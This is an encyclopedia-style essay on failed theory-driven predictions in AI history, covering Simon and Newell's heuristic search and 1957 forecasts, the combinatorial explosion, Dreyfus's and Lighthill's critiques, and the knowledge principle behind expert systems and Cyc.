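# Failed theory-driven predictions in the history of AI research

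## What a theory-driven prediction is and how to tell that it failed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its members and critics have been forecasting its future ever since. Some expected machines to have the full range of human abilities within a generation, while others expected that one approach or another would never achieve this. Many based these forecasts on a view of what intelligence is.

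A theory-driven prediction is a forecast derived from a theory, which is a general claim about what intelligence is or requires. Auxiliary assumptions, often unstated, connect the theory to real machines and dates. If the theory and assumptions all hold, the forecast follows.

Suppose a linguist in 1960 believes that understanding a language means knowing its grammar. She assumes that English has about ten thousand grammar rules, that her team can write out a thousand a year, and that a computer can apply them fast enough to follow a conversation. She concludes that a computer will understand English by 1970. Her auxiliary assumptions, not her theory, supply both the date and the idea that a computer could know a grammar at all.

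### Theories, trends and hunches

People also forecast AI without any theory of intelligence. Some extend a measured trend. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, and engineers projected his curve for decades without explaining why it should hold. Others rely on their feel for the field. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He called this a guess, and a critic can examine little behind it except his experience.

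Real forecasts often mix these methods. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked early AI forecasts against their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that one collection of published forecasts includes only three of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolate the growth of computing power until it matches an estimate of the brain's. This gives a date when the hardware will exist, but predicting human-level AI around that date also requires the theory that hardware of that size is most of what a mind needs.

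*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a fuller classification. It counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions by content into four types. Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, as when Alan Turing expected machines to reach a 30 per cent pass rate on his conversation test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional, such as the claim that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI becomes cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a procedure will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The loosest type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims of impossibility and general claims about what AI needs or how it will behave. The paper also sorts predictions by the method used to make them.

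| Method | What supports the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Known causes and their effects | Routine in physics, rare in AI |
| Non-causal model | A pattern extended into the future | Moore's law |
| Outside view | Cases that look similar | Other measures of computing grew exponentially, so AI will too |
| Philosophical argument | Reasoning about minds and machines | A theorem of logic rules out machine minds |
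| Expert judgement | Experience in the field | The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop |
| Non-expert judgement | Opinion from outside the field | A famous physicist's view of AI |

Theory-driven predictions have no row of their own. Most belong with the philosophical arguments and a few with the causal models, and expert judgement usually fills the gaps between their premises. Armstrong and colleagues class the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as a plan that rests on expert judgement and the outside view, but its first paragraph also contains a theory, the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

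### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Much of the argument since Dartmouth has been about two ways of building an intelligent machine.

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gives a small example. A blind robot can pick things up, let go and move between two places, "here" and "there". Everything at "here" is red, and the robot must get a red thing to "there". The programmer writes the facts as sentences of logic (nothing is in both places at once; whatever the robot holds is where the robot is) and adds rules for what each action changes. The machine can then deduce a plan: let go, go to "here", pick something up, go to "there". Anyone can inspect each step. But the programmer must also write down everything an action leaves unchanged, and Michie reported that these extra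 sentences made automatic deduction intractable even in this toy world.

A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The connection strengths are the network's parameters. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted that simulated networks had a few thousand neurons at most, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion (the modern count is 86 billion). He called this research important but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology (Muehlhauser reprints the passage).

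Training sets the network's parameters. The network receives an example and produces an output, a program measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a parameter w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After millions or billions of steps, the network can do things that nobody wrote rules for. A large language model is a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further.

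Scaling means improving a neural network by using more parameters, data and computation while leaving the method largely unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had a very similar design to GPT-2 (2019) but 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that can be reached by "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that require "insight", meaning a new idea. They think people can forecast grind quite well and insight hardly at all. Many theory-driven predictions about neural networks amount to the claim that scaling is grind and that intelligence requires insight.

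### Ways for a forecast to fail

Sometimes a prediction is wrong only about the date. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer didn't beat the champion until 1997.

In other cases the predicted event happens, but by a method the forecaster had ruled out. Michie wrote that recent work on dialogue left no doubt that only "knowledge-based systems" could solve machine translation. He supported this with a good example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because "they" feared violence. To choose between the masculine and feminine "they" in French, a translator must know which group is likelier to fear violence. If "feared violence" is changed to "advocated revolution", the answer flips. Knowledge of this kind extends to most of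 social and political life. Machines now translate well using neural networks trained on text, without anyone having written that knowledge down for them. A defender of Michie could reply that the networks have absorbed it into their parameters, and perhaps they have, but a laboratory that followed his advice in 1973 would have tried to build an explicit store of knowledge.

Other forecasters declared an outcome impossible and then somebody achieved it. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers cannot have intuition, and that translation takes intuition because the elements of two languages do not match one to one. Whether a prediction like this failed depends largely on its scope, since a broad claim can be false while a narrower version is true. Muehlhauser points out that Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, often called something impossible for a "digital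 computer" when his argument concerned only computers running the symbolic programs of the day.

Many other predictions are too vague to score. In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future". John McCarthy, who co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take five to 500 years. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 and raises the question of whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, so we often can't tell whether someone who was right half the time judged her own reliability well. She did if she claimed 50 per cent confidence, but not if she claimed 90.

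A reader can sometimes extract a testable claim from an argument that seems to have none. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine minds. By that theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true sentence that it cannot prove, and Lucas held that a human can see that the sentence is true. His conclusion sets no limit on what a machine can do in practice, but Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Extracting a prediction often shows how little an argument rules out. Armstrong and colleagues also discuss the mathematical result that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This does not prove that AI is impossible, because a program could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

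### Why a failed forecast does not identify the false premise

A theory-driven prediction has the form "if the theory and the auxiliary assumptions are true, then the forecast will come true". If the forecast turns out false, at least one of those premises is false, but we cannot tell from logic alone which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, in the early nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. The false premise was the auxiliary assumption that no other planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, and astronomers looked for another planet, but in this case the false premise was Newton's theory itself.

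The imaginary linguist is in the same position when 1970 arrives and no computer understands English. Perhaps the grammar runs to a million rules, or the computer is too slow, or knowing a grammar is not the same as understanding. The failure alone is consistent with her supporters' view that she needs ten more years and with her critics' view that the theory is wrong.

Claims of impossibility have the same structure. A theorist holds that an ability requires a certain ingredient and that neural networks lack it, and concludes that no neural network will ever have the ability. When a network does acquire the ability, either the ability never required the ingredient or the network acquired the ingredient in training. Telling which is true takes evidence about the network's internal workings or about how it fails.

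Further evidence can narrow the choice. If computers become a thousand times faster and the grammar program still cannot follow a conversation, lack of speed was not the only obstacle. But a critic has to find the assumptions before testing them, and forecasters seldom list them. Armstrong and colleagues call this more an art than a science, and they allow the critic to add premises that the forecaster never consciously used. In Lucas's case, they find the premise that a real program on a real machine resembles a logically omniscient formal system more than it resembles a human being, who can function despite holding inconsistent beliefs. They find two premises behind the Dartmouth proposal. The first is that human intuition about which tasks are hard can be trusted. The second is that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary. Anyone who expected AI on the computers of the time was assuming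 this, because the IBM 701, a leading model, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues admit that such reconstructions are partly subjective. The conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate intelligence could be true even if both Dartmouth premises were false.

### What the early forecasters actually wrote

This analysis is useful only if the forecaster actually made the forecast. Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known quotations.

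One of these is Simon's statement of 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser notes that the surrounding paragraph discusses which jobs will remain for people. Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical environments, in some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and in face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting human-level AI. The context softens the claim less than this suggests, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them. In the same way, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave him the typing and spend her time on legal work. Simon qualified his claim with the word "technologically", and as a claim about capability it was wrong by 1980.

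The second quotation is less reliable. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at once, according to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project that Darrach was describing, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article is also careless with names, misspelling that of the robot, Shakey, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". However, Minsky and Raphael had reputations to protect, and Muehlhauser could not locate the long rebuttal that Minsky reportedly wrote. It is more sensible to replace the quotation with a sufficiently optimistic prediction that Minsky published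 under his own name in 1967, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". *This week in The History of AI*, an online series, still presents the *Life* quotation as Minsky's "bold claim" and describes the robot as "Shakey the Dog".

A poll from 1972 gives a broader view of opinion in the field. Michie published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, a longer wait than in almost all later surveys up to 2015. The poll seems to have offered only five options, so some people who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. AI Impacts' *Michie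 Survey* reports that almost all respondents expected a wait of more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's 27 per cent.

The respondents who said 20 years or less were wrong, but they were a minority. It is harder to tell how far back that caution went, because by 1972 the field had been through about 15 years of slow progress. Some people had certainly been cautious earlier. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic, and he told them he was not at all converted. The poll also doesn't test any theory, since it recorded dates without the reasoning behind them, and Michie himself wrote that the field lacked an objective basis for such forecasts. But it does suggest that famous quotations are a poor sample of opinion. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic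 than surveys, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Later writers have then chosen among the public statements, often because of how badly they turned out.

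## Intelligence as search guided by rules of thumb

Simon's chess prediction was based on a theory of problem solving that he developed in the 1950s with Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California. They held that solving a problem means searching. The solver starts in one situation and tries steps that lead to other situations until some sequence of steps reaches the goal. Most interesting problems have too many possible sequences to try them all, so an intelligent solver relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing promising steps. A woman who looks for her lost keys first in the pockets of yesterday's coat is using a heuristic, which usually saves time but isn't guaranteed to work.

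Newell and Simon meant this theory to describe people as well as machines. They asked volunteers to think aloud while solving logic puzzles, and compared the transcripts with the steps their programs took.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

They wrote their first program, the Logic Theorist, with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. It was meant to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) survey of Newell's career, reports that the team chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia*. The program produced its first proof on 9 August 1956.

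The theorem was (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means "if a statement implies its own negation, it is false". The program had an axiom, (A ∨ A) → A, where ∨ means "or". Substituting ¬p for A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "x → y" as "¬x ∨ y", so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which completes the proof. Each step is trivial, but choosing these steps from all the possible axioms, substitutions and rewritings is difficult. The program's heuristics did this by favouring formulas that resembled the target.

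The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it attempted. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes with a systematic procedure and no heuristics, as Dreyfus (1965) pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The domain was easier than it looked because this part of logic has a mechanical test for whether a formula is a theorem.

The General Problem Solver, begun in 1957, was meant to separate the method of solving problems from the details of any one task. It used means-ends analysis, which finds the biggest difference between the present situation and the goal, then chooses a step that reduces it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The biggest difference is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, which a flight would remove. But she is not at the airport and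 has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become new problems, which she tackles in the same way.

The General Problem Solver solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river, but a programmer first had to tell it which facts mattered and which steps were available. To plan a trip, for example, the programmer would have to specify that the traveller's location, money and tickets are relevant and the colour of her suitcase is not. Laird and Rosenbloom count choosing the relevant facts and steps as a key insight in solving any problem.

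Newell and Simon (1975) stated the theory in its most general form in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. An ordinary programmable computer is one such system. According to the physical symbol system hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Their second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic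 search.

Newell and Simon presented both hypotheses as empirical claims that could be false. They also counted the lack of well-specified rivals as evidence, although the rivals they discussed were two schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt theory, not neural networks. Neural networks now make the first hypothesis hard to judge. They run on digital computers, which seems to support the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. But Newell and Simon thought not only that a computer could be intelligent but that operations on symbols would produce that intelligence, and nobody writes such symbols into a neural network.

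Neither hypothesis implies a date. If symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, a suitable program exists in principle, but finding it could still take a century.

### The 1957 address and its four predictions

The dates came from an after-dinner address that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as factory scheduling, and Simon started from what it could not yet do. The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the text. Its argument has four stated premises:

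1. Most important decisions are ill-structured. The relevant facts may be words instead of numbers, the goal may be vague, or no workable algorithm may exist.
2. People solve ill-structured problems by heuristic methods, and researchers now have the elements of a theory of these methods.
3. Any large, fast computer can be programmed to use the same methods, including those we call intuition and insight.
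4. A few programs already do so, and research is moving quickly.

Simon supported the fourth premise by citing a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another that played a fair game of draughts (checkers), a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, and the Logic Theorist. He warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

His ten-year forecast also required him to assume that methods which worked on small problems would soon work on large ones. He left this assumption unstated, but Newell, Shaw and Simon made it explicit the following year. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power.

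Simon predicted that by late 1967 a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would have discovered and proved an important new theorem. He also expected computers to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. None of this had happened by then.

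The chess prediction, the easiest to judge, took 40 years to come true instead of ten. In 1967 the strongest program, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), played creditable tournament chess, according to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968).

Whether the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what counts as important. In the mid-1960s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for its proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, which the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus discovered that historians credit the same proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open since the 1930s. The result was new and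 difficult, but few mathematicians outside the area would have called it important. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the prediction has come true on any reasonable reading, between 29 and 59 years late.

The music prediction has no clear criterion for success. A judge whom Simon trusted already found the Illinois compositions "aesthetically interesting" in 1957. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, so on a generous reading the prediction came true in the 1990s.

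Simon's prediction about psychology was his most accurate. By 1975 he and Newell reported that information processing was the leading point of view in cognitive psychology, and that symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving and long-term memory. They were hardly neutral judges, but the claim is broadly right. However, cognitive psychology is only one branch of psychology, and most theories of personality or group behaviour, for example, never took the form of programs.

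In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon replied, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. This is defensible as a claim about direction, since Simon named four things that computers would eventually do, or partly do, at a time when most people thought of them as calculators. But the predictions were startling because he gave them a ten-year limit, and he was wrong about the timing by a factor of about four on chess and possibly more on mathematics.

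### The combinatorial explosion

The unstated premise failed largely because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps a solver looks ahead. A solver that has B choices at each step and looks D steps ahead has B^D sequences to consider. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives 35^4, or about 1.5 million lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead gives about 2 trillion. Papert estimated about seven legal moves per position in draughts, which helps explain why Arthur Samuel's draughts program could beat a former Connecticut champion while chess programs were still losing to beginners.

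| Moves ahead | Chess, all 35 moves | Draughts, all 7 moves | Chess, best 5 moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 49 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,401 | 625 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 117,649 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 5.8 million | 390,625 |

A computer that examines a thousand lines a second needs 25 minutes to look four moves ahead and 71 years to look eight moves ahead. Each extra move multiplies the work by 35, so even a machine a thousand times faster can look just under two moves further in the same time.

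The last column of the table shows why heuristics are useful. With a rule that keeps only the five most promising moves in each position, an eight-move search takes less computation than a full four-move search. But the rule has to be very reliable. If it keeps the best move nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it keeps the best move at all eight steps is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. On a two-step problem, the same rule succeeds 81 per cent of the time and looks excellent.

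Small problems therefore make a heuristic look better than it is. They are also often small because someone has already done the hard work of formulating them. The programmer of the General Problem Solver decided what the states and steps were before the search began. This takes little effort in a logic exercise, but an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, one of Simon's examples of an ill-structured problem, has to work out what a good policy would be.

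Similar predictions failed across the field. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, said in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. In 1957 a researcher promised that within two years a device would be able to read a whole printed page. By 1959 the best estimate was five years, and in 1963 an expert expected no versatile print reader in the foreseeable future. Dreyfus, who collected these cases, also quotes the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote that machine translation researchers had quickly solved a great many problems and mistook the remaining few for a small gap, because they had solved the simplest ones first.

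### Why chess was a poor test

Early researchers chose chess partly because it was hard. They also expected the essence of great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. They thought that a few principles lay behind all intelligence and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Feigenbaum and McCorduck observe that there was evidence against this at the time, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

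Chess also lacks much of what makes ordinary problems hard. Simon listed three kinds of ill-structured problem in 1957, and chess clearly illustrates only one of them, the kind with no workable algorithm. Its goal is clear because checkmate is easy to recognise, and its rules specify every legal move. A program could therefore master chess without making any progress on problems with unclear goals.

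In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs might explore a million. They accepted that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but they called it a much less promising direction than it had once seemed, and listed this among the important findings of chess research. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute force, using special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second.

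Programmers had also found a way to prune the search without discarding the best move. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it need not examine the other replies. At its most effective, this technique, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the 2 trillion lines of an eight-move search to about 3 million. Newell himself contributed to the brute-force approach. He had observed that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, a chance discussion of this fact some 20 years later led to hardware that checked all these moves in parallel.

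Deep Blue still searched and judged positions by rules of thumb, which supports a modest version of the theory in which heuristic search is a powerful technique. It doesn't support the hope that a champion program would reveal how people think, since Deep Blue could not play draughts or do unrelated work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces part of the mistake to an assumption about which tasks are hard. Because people find chess difficult and recognising a face easy, they naturally assume that a machine that can play chess has done the difficult part. Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. Recognising your mother was far beyond the machines of 1957, and people underrate the task because they are unaware of the processing it takes.

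### The first step and the moon

Criticism of the address began within months. In March 1958 the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman sent the journal a letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, in which he jokingly offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The joke has some logic, because a single success refutes the claim that machines will never do something, but no failure to date refutes the claim that they will do it some day. It is slightly unfair to Simon, who had set a deadline. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Bellman also had a more substantial complaint. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without carefully defining those words as applied to machines. Simon and Newell's published *Reply* addressed the charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible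 and sensationalist.

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, objected to predicting success at hard tasks from early success at easy ones. The prediction is justified only if the tasks lie on a single continuum, and Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had assumed this without evidence. Feigenbaum and a co-editor had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that standard, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Climbing brings him closer to the moon but will never get him there. The error is usually called the first-step fallacy, a name Mitchell credits to Bar-Hillel.

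The objection identifies the premise that Simon left unstated. It shows that a first step need not lie on the way to the goal, but people who use it sometimes forget that it does not prove any particular step leads nowhere.

Britain's Science Research Council received similar criticism from James Lighthill, an eminent hydrodynamicist. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill listed many authors but no specific papers. Even so, Lighthill saw the main technical problem. According to the *Lighthill report* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he held that the combinatorial explosion made general methods impractical, so that each problem needed its own detailed heuristics, and that chess programs were no better than human amateurs. According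 to one of the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, the report was the basis for a British decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years useful automation would become ordinary engineering, computer models of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between, which included general-purpose robots. The first two predictions were reasonable, but the third was wrong, since researchers were still building such robots in 1998 and have not stopped. He had correctly explained why the methods of his day failed, but the third prediction also depended on nobody finding better ones.

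Mitchell restated the first-step objection in 2021, listing three systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3. The first two support her argument, because today's general-purpose systems owe very little to either. GPT-3 counts against it, because developers have since scaled up the same kind of network and trained it further, producing systems that write software, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Whatever these systems still lack, GPT-3 was a step towards a much wider range of abilities. The objection gave no way to tell in advance that GPT-3 differed from Deep Blue.

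### What Dreyfus said computers could not do

Besides questioning other people's forecasts, Dreyfus drew predictions from his own theory of what intelligence requires. He argued that people use three abilities that search programs lack. "Fringe consciousness" lets a chess player sense that one corner of the board deserves attention before she calculates anything. People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Finally, "ambiguity tolerance" lets them leave a word or an idea partly vague until the context makes it clear.

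His argument that machines need these abilities starts from his view that digital computers can handle only explicit, separate facts. The facts that might matter when betting on a horse race, for example, are endless. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such fact will never finish, but if it ignores some, it will sometimes miss the decisive one.

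Dreyfus concluded that computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses, but would make only limited progress on complex formal games such as chess and go. He called a further group of activities totally intractable, including solving riddles, translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. His table of the kinds of program suited to each area listed "None" for this group.

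The chess claim was tested first. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game next to his sentence that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. His reading fits the sentence, but he had also written in the same paper that the evidence suggested "the boundary is near". Digital computers have since made at least some progress on every item in his intractable group. They have beaten the best human players at go as well as chess, they translate well enough for daily use, and they recognise faces in poor photographs.

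Dreyfus's reasons have held up better than his conclusions. Muehlhauser judges that his criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong and colleagues call his analysis of the difficulties astoundingly prescient for an outsider but find that he pushed his predictions to extremes. Nobody built a good translation program by searching through explicit rules of the kind he attacked. He also quoted with approval Shannon's idea of a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which describes a modern neural network fairly well.

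But Dreyfus expected that computer to need different hardware. He wrote that in the long run we must think of "non-digital automata". If he used "digital computer" only as shorthand for the symbolic programs of the time, as Muehlhauser suggests, most of the paper is still defensible, except for that passage.

Papert had already identified the faulty premise in 1968, which was Dreyfus's assumption that a machine built from definite parts can represent only definite things. Papert answered that *x* can be a definite symbol while the number it stands for remains open. Neural networks do something similar on a large scale. A network that reads the word "bank" represents it as a long list of exact numbers, and those numbers change as the surrounding words make a riverbank or a lender the more likely meaning. Papert answered the story about the races more simply, by saying that human gamblers miss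 decisive facts too.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of the computer, and wrote that his theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". In Papert's view, Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital machines from the "puny" ones of the first decade, without asking whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

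## Intelligence as a store of explicit knowledge

Some researchers drew a different lesson from the combinatorial explosion. They concluded that programs searched so much because they contained too little knowledge. Their favourite evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others began at Stanford University in 1965 to work out how the atoms in a molecule fit together. For one compound, C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1.3 million. Basic chemistry removed about 200,000 more, and rules for reading a magnetic resonance instrument left one candidate.

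In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) turned this experience into a theory called the knowledge principle, which holds that a program does a hard task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", meaning the facts, methods and rules of thumb of its field. They added that intelligence requires no undiscovered reasoning method, and that much of the knowledge must be explicit so that people and programs can inspect, correct and reuse it.

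The principle doesn't specify how a machine should get the knowledge. Optimists and pessimists both assumed that people would have to write it in, at least at first. The optimists saw this as a very large clerical job, but the pessimists thought it could never be finished.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The first commercial products of this approach were expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks. One early system, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research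 consortium, MCC. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s, having produced parallel computers specialised for logical deduction but not the intelligent machines originally planned.

Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed on whether the expert systems boom was a second failed forecast of general AI, but he leans towards the view that most of the hype concerned narrow commercial programs. An excited *Fortune* article of 1982, for example, ended by warning that computer "thought" was still many years from rising above the idiot level. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, because they feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster. Expert systems support the knowledge principle on narrow tasks, but hardly anyone expected them to test it on broad ones.

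### Cyc and the threshold for learning

Expert systems failed badly outside their subject. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines an old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. A person facing an unfamiliar problem falls back on general knowledge, or on an analogy with something she knows better. Lenat wanted to give a machine the same resources, and in 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began a project called Cyc at MCC.

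*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes how the team worked through an encyclopedia, encoding what each article stated and then what its writer had taken for granted. They stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with labelled slots. The slots for smelting recorded that it is an industrial process, takes metal ore and coke as inputs, happens in blast furnaces, and is a case of reducing a metal oxide. The rest came from more general frames. Once the team had described transporting, they could describe irrigation by adding little more than the pipes and ditches that carry the water and the pumps or gravity that move it.

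The article on coke did not explain why anyone would use up coke and ore to make metal. Its readers already knew that the metal must be worth more, so the Cyc team entered a general rule that the outputs of an industrial process are worth more than its inputs. Another of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To reach the same conclusion, Cyc needed rules such as that people react only to events they know about, and that news of a famous man's death reaches his old enemies.

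Most such rules have exceptions. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. During heart surgery you can see the heart, and in total darkness you can see neither. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team eventually attached every rule to the contexts in which it holds. They also stopped assigning each rule a numerical certainty, because nobody knew the real probabilities.

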